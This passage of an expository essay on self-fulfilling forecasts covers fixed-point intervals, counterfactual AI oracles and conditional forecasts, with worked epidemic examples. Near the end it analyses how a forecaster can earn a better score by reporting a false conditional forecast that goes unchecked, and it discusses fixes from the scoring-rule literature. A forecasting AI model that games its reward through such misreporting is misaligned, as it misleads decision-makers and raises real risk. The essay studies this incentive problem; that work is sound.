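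Changing how the audience reacts to silence or to wide ranges would not help. Every fixed point contains s. If s is at most 1/2, the fixed point also contains 1, the reaction to the single number s, and therefore 0, the reaction to 1. If s is above 1/2, it contains 0, the reaction to s, and therefore 1, the reaction to 0. The only interval that contains both 0 and 1 is the full range, so the full range is the only possible fixed point for any audience that follows the threshold rule for single numbers.

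Heitzig argues that when the method returns the full range, the question really is indeterminate, because the method would have found a narrower fixed point if there were one. This is correct, but the indeterminacy is about how people will interpret the answer. Once the agency knows that these policymakers go by the midpoint, it knows what will happen if it reports the full range.

### Audiences that allow a narrower range

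Heitzig assumes that the audience's reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and that its reaction to a set always lies within the range of its reactions to the numbers in that set. Under these assumptions, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline f(∅) to an equilibrium, the self-consistent number that a forecaster would approach by starting from the baseline and repeatedly announcing the outcome of the previous announcement.

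For example, let the probability of a bank run be 0.2 + 0.6p if the forecaster announces p, and 0.3 if the forecaster refuses to answer. Starting from 0.3 and repeatedly announcing the resulting probability gives 0.38, 0.428, 0.457 and so on, approaching 0.5. The answer is "from 0.3 to 0.5".

The table compares this audience with three others that all judge an interval by its midpoint. Heitzig's description covers only the first row, but the step-by-step method works for all four.

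| Reaction to a single number p | Baseline | Self-consistent number | Smallest self-consistent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.7 | 0.5625 | 0.48 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 if p is at most 1/2, otherwise 0.4 | 0.5 | none | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 1 if p is at most 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | none | 0 to 1 |

In the first two rows, the interval is informative, but a single number would also have been self-consistent. Heitzig's description requires a continuous reaction to single numbers, so it applies only where the 1954 theorem already guarantees a self-consistent number.

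In the third row, distancing reduces the risk without eliminating it, so the jump at 1/2 is smaller. Every number is wrong, but the set "from 40% to 70%" is correct and, unlike silence, rules out much of the range. The agency would have to weigh this set against a slightly wrong number. Announcing 0.51 leads to a probability of 0.4, an error of 0.11, and some readers might prefer that to a correct interval 0.3 wide.

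The baseline can also decide which of several futures the answer describes. In Heitzig's start-up example, the self-consistent forecasts of success are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline, the probability of success after a refusal, is 0.4. If investors judged every interval by its midpoint, the answer would run from 0.1 to 0.4. If the baseline were 0.85 instead, it would run from 0.85 to 0.9. In Heitzig's original example, however, wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the outcome towards 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set is then a block from 0.10 to about 0.26 with a few isolated points above it, and it omits both 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig therefore describes a second version that must include every self-consistent number, which gives "from 0.1 to 0.9". This treats all three forecasts equally but gives the founder very little information.

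### Finding the answer in practice

The theorem guarantees that a smallest fixed point exists, but repeated steps may not reach it. Suppose people react only to the highest number in a set, with the response function 0.2 + 0.6p. The steps produce an infinite list, 0.3, 0.38, 0.428 and so on, which approaches 0.5 but never includes it. People who are given the whole list react to its upper limit, 0.5, and so bring about a probability of 0.5, which is not on the list. Heitzig avoids this problem by allowing only sets that include their own limits.

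If the reaction also changes continuously as the set changes, adding the limits once is enough to complete the answer. Continuity is therefore needed to calculate the answer, though not for the answer to exist. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related general result about rules that revise sets of probability distributions. If such a rule is monotone and continuous, repeated revision approaches its smallest and largest fixed points. The paper's sets are never empty, so its framework has no equivalent of a refusal.

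A harder problem is that Heitzig assumes the reaction to every possible set is known. If the agency uses only whole percentages, there are 101 possible numbers, 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets. The agency sees only the outcome of the report it makes, so if it publishes one forecast each winter, it would need more than five thousand winters to try every interval once. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the outcomes of the reports the agency doesn't make.

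For some audiences, the agency needs to know much less. In the threshold example, it needs only the reactions to a refusal, to 0.3 and to 1, because these extend the interval to the full range. Under the conditions in Heitzig's description, it needs only the reactions to a refusal and to the single numbers that follow from it. But to know that those conditions hold, it must know something about how people react to ranges in general.

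### Forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them

The agency can avoid the circularity by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains how to reward a counterfactual oracle, a system that occasionally erases its answer before anyone reads it. After an erasure, a machine waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. Otherwise, the system receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

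Only hidden answers affect the reward, and a hidden answer cannot influence the outcome. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and the outbreak has probability s when nobody sees the answer. The expected penalty for answering p is proportional to s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p², which is lowest at p = s. This formula does not depend on how the audience reacts to published numbers, so a best answer exists even for the threshold audience.

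The probability after a hidden answer equals the probability after an ordinary abstention only if people react to both kinds of silence in the same way, and they may not. A machine that hides answers at random does so equally often in every kind of winter, so people can infer nothing about the winter from a missing answer. But if an agency abstains for a reason, people may work out the reason.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. Each company's profit was between 0 and 25 if the forecast stayed hidden. If people read the forecast, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since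 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network's training did not reward that forecast.

The error can be much larger in the threshold example. Publishing 0.3 when s = 0.3 makes an outbreak certain, and publishing 0.7 when s = 0.7 prevents one. Both cases support Heitzig's objection that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world once someone has read it.

The objection holds if readers treat the number as a forecast of this winter. But the agency's statement, "If we had published nothing, the probability would have been 0.7", remains true after distancing has prevented the outbreak. Such a statement can work well as a warning, since people usually want to hear about a danger in time to avert it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes this point about questions on future risks, where the best predictions are of events that people then prevent.

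The number has a serious limitation as a guide to policy, though, because it depends on what people would have done without a forecast, including any distancing they would have imposed. A figure of 0.3 could mean that the virus is fairly harmless, or that it is dangerous and policymakers usually act in time. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that a prediction of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when they do not see the prediction. The problem grows as people come to rely on forecasts. If a government always waits for the agency's bulletin before acting, the forecast for a winter without one describes a winter in which the government has not yet acted.

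The agency could ask a predictor to imagine that its answer has no influence, without ever actually hiding an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such questions but warns of a problem when the predictor's data rule out the premise. The probability of an event given a premise is the probability of both divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is ruled out, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer could appear valid. Occasionally hiding an answer avoids the problem because the premise is then sometimes true.

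The same paper suggests that a second copy of the predictor could assess whether releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm. In the threshold example with s = 0.3, the first copy would output 0.3 and the second would predict that publishing 0.3 makes an outbreak certain. The agency would then know both probabilities but still have to decide what to publish.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is generally pessimistic about asking a predictor to assume that nobody sees its output. Even if people ignore this predictor, they may read the output of other predictors that estimate what it would have said. Its answer could then influence the world through theirs. An agency that publishes its model faces this problem if newspapers run their own copies.

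A less detailed question sometimes has the same answer whether or not people read that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer from a fixed list is the same as it would have been after a blank answer. Suppose the agency may publish only "outbreak likely" or "outbreak unlikely". If an outbreak has probability 0.9 after a blank answer and 0.8 after "outbreak likely", then "outbreak likely" is the best answer in both cases. The threshold audience reacts too strongly for the question to have this property. With s = 0.3, "outbreak unlikely" is the best answer after a blank answer, but policymakers who read it do nothing, and the outbreak follows.

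### Forecasts for each possible response

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each response the audience might choose. In the epidemic example of Boeken and colleagues, on which the threshold example rests, the agency could announce:

- if the government imposes distancing, the probability of an outbreak is 0;
- if it does not, the probability is 1.

Both statements remain true whatever the government does next, even if a council chooses its policy to embarrass the agency. They also give the government the information it most needs, unlike silence or the range from 0 to 1.

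Boeken and colleagues prove a theorem about when this works. Let F be the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. They call Y given A forecast-invariant if the probability of Y after each response is the same whatever the forecaster announced. In their notation,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where "do" again marks an intervention. If this holds, the right-hand side is a correct conditional forecast, because announcing it does not change it.

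The theorem concerns causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what can influence what. A diagram guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists exactly when the response A separates the forecast F from the outcome Y. If no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome, separation means that the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the response. In the epidemic example, the forecast affects infections only through the decision on distancing, so the guarantee holds.

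The guarantee fails if the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the response. The proof takes two different distributions of the outcome, P₀ and P₁, and constructs an audience that makes every forecast wrong. The outcome follows P₀ if the forecast gives P₁ for any response, and P₁ otherwise. As with the theorem of 1954, a particular audience may still allow a correct forecast when the guarantee fails, for example because its reactions are continuous.

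For example, suppose that frightened people stay at home whenever the agency puts the risk without distancing above 1/2, even if the government does nothing. If their caution prevents an outbreak that is otherwise certain, no number is correct for the case without distancing. This is the same problem as in the threshold example, now in one half of the conditional forecast. The agency can fix it by also conditioning on what the public does, but the forecast is then longer and has more cases to estimate.

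A different problem arises when a hidden factor affects both policy and outbreaks. Suppose half of all winters are severe, and policymakers can tell which ones. With distancing, an outbreak has probability 0.5 in a severe winter and 0 in a mild one. After a reassuring forecast, policymakers impose distancing only in severe winters, so outbreaks follow distancing half the time. After an alarming forecast, they impose it every winter, so outbreaks follow distancing a quarter of the time. The probability of an outbreak given distancing depends on the forecast, although distancing works equally well in both cases. The agency could avoid this by giving separate figures for mild and severe winters.

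### What a conditional forecast leaves open

Readers cannot tell from the conditional forecast in the epidemic example whether there will be an outbreak. They also need the probability that the government will impose distancing, which may depend on what the agency publishes. If the agency also forecasts the government's decision, the government can react to that forecast, and the original problem returns.

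How informative a conditional forecast is therefore depends on how much remains uncertain once people have chosen. In an epidemic, the effect of distancing is still uncertain after people decide to distance, so a conditional forecast is useful. It is useless for SIP9000, the computer that had to predict which bulb the Negator would light, because the Negator's response is the event being predicted. SIP9000 could say only that if the blue bulb lights, the blue bulb will light. The households that each decided whether to stay at home are an intermediate case. The agency can correctly say that the probability of an outbreak equals the share of households that go out, but no household can learn from this what the others will do.

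A forecast can also be conditional on the agency's own report. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose must predict what would follow if the system released a given number. In the threshold example, it would give an outbreak a probability of 1 after a report of 0.3 and a probability of 0 after a report of 0.8. Each of these is an ordinary prediction about a hypothetical announcement, so none requires a fixed point. Bengio and colleagues note that the fixed-point problem arises only later, when the surrounding code chooses what to release. The agency could publish the full list of predictions, but the list would be a new report with its own effect on the outbreak, which the predictions about single numbers would not cover.

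### Checking conditional forecasts and rewarding honesty

People can check a conditional forecast only for the response they choose. Suppose no virus is circulating, but the agency announces that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The government imposes distancing, no outbreak happens, and the forecast appears to be right. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct, because it is right for the responses that actually occur. A fully correct forecast must also be right for the responses that don't occur.

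Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The first remaining challenge Alexander lists is conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Success on traditional questions may not carry over, because each conditional question has at least one answer that nobody can check directly.

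A forecaster can exploit this by reporting a false conditional forecast, which earns a better score than the true one in an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work. To put the example in terms of an outbreak, suppose the government will close either schools or restaurants, choosing the policy for which the forecaster announces the lower probability of an outbreak. The true probability of an outbreak is 0.5 if it closes schools and 0.75 if it closes restaurants.

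If the agency honestly announces both figures, the government closes the schools and the agency's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead announces a false 0.8 for closing schools and the correct 0.75 for closing restaurants, the government closes the restaurants. The agency's expected squared error falls to 0.1875, because an event with probability 0.75 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.5. Nobody tests the figure for schools, and the country has a higher risk of an outbreak.

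*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that this kind of problem prevents a decision-maker from relying on conditional forecasts to choose the best action. It also describes a 2011 result that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by sometimes picking each action at random. For instance, the government could choose at random, with a 99% chance of following its preferred policy and a 1% chance of following the other. It would multiply the agency's penalty by 100/99 if it followed the preferred policy and by 100 if it followed the other. On average, the two forecasts then count equally, whichever policy the government prefers, so the agency does best by being honest about both. The drawback is that the government must adopt a policy it believes to be worse in about one winter in a hundred.

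Another solution, which *Joint Scoring Rules* attributes to Oesterheld and Conitzer, lets the expert choose the action and pays them in proportion to how well things turn out. An agency paid this way would close the schools. But because the payment depends only on the result, the agency has no reason to state the probability of an outbreak accurately.
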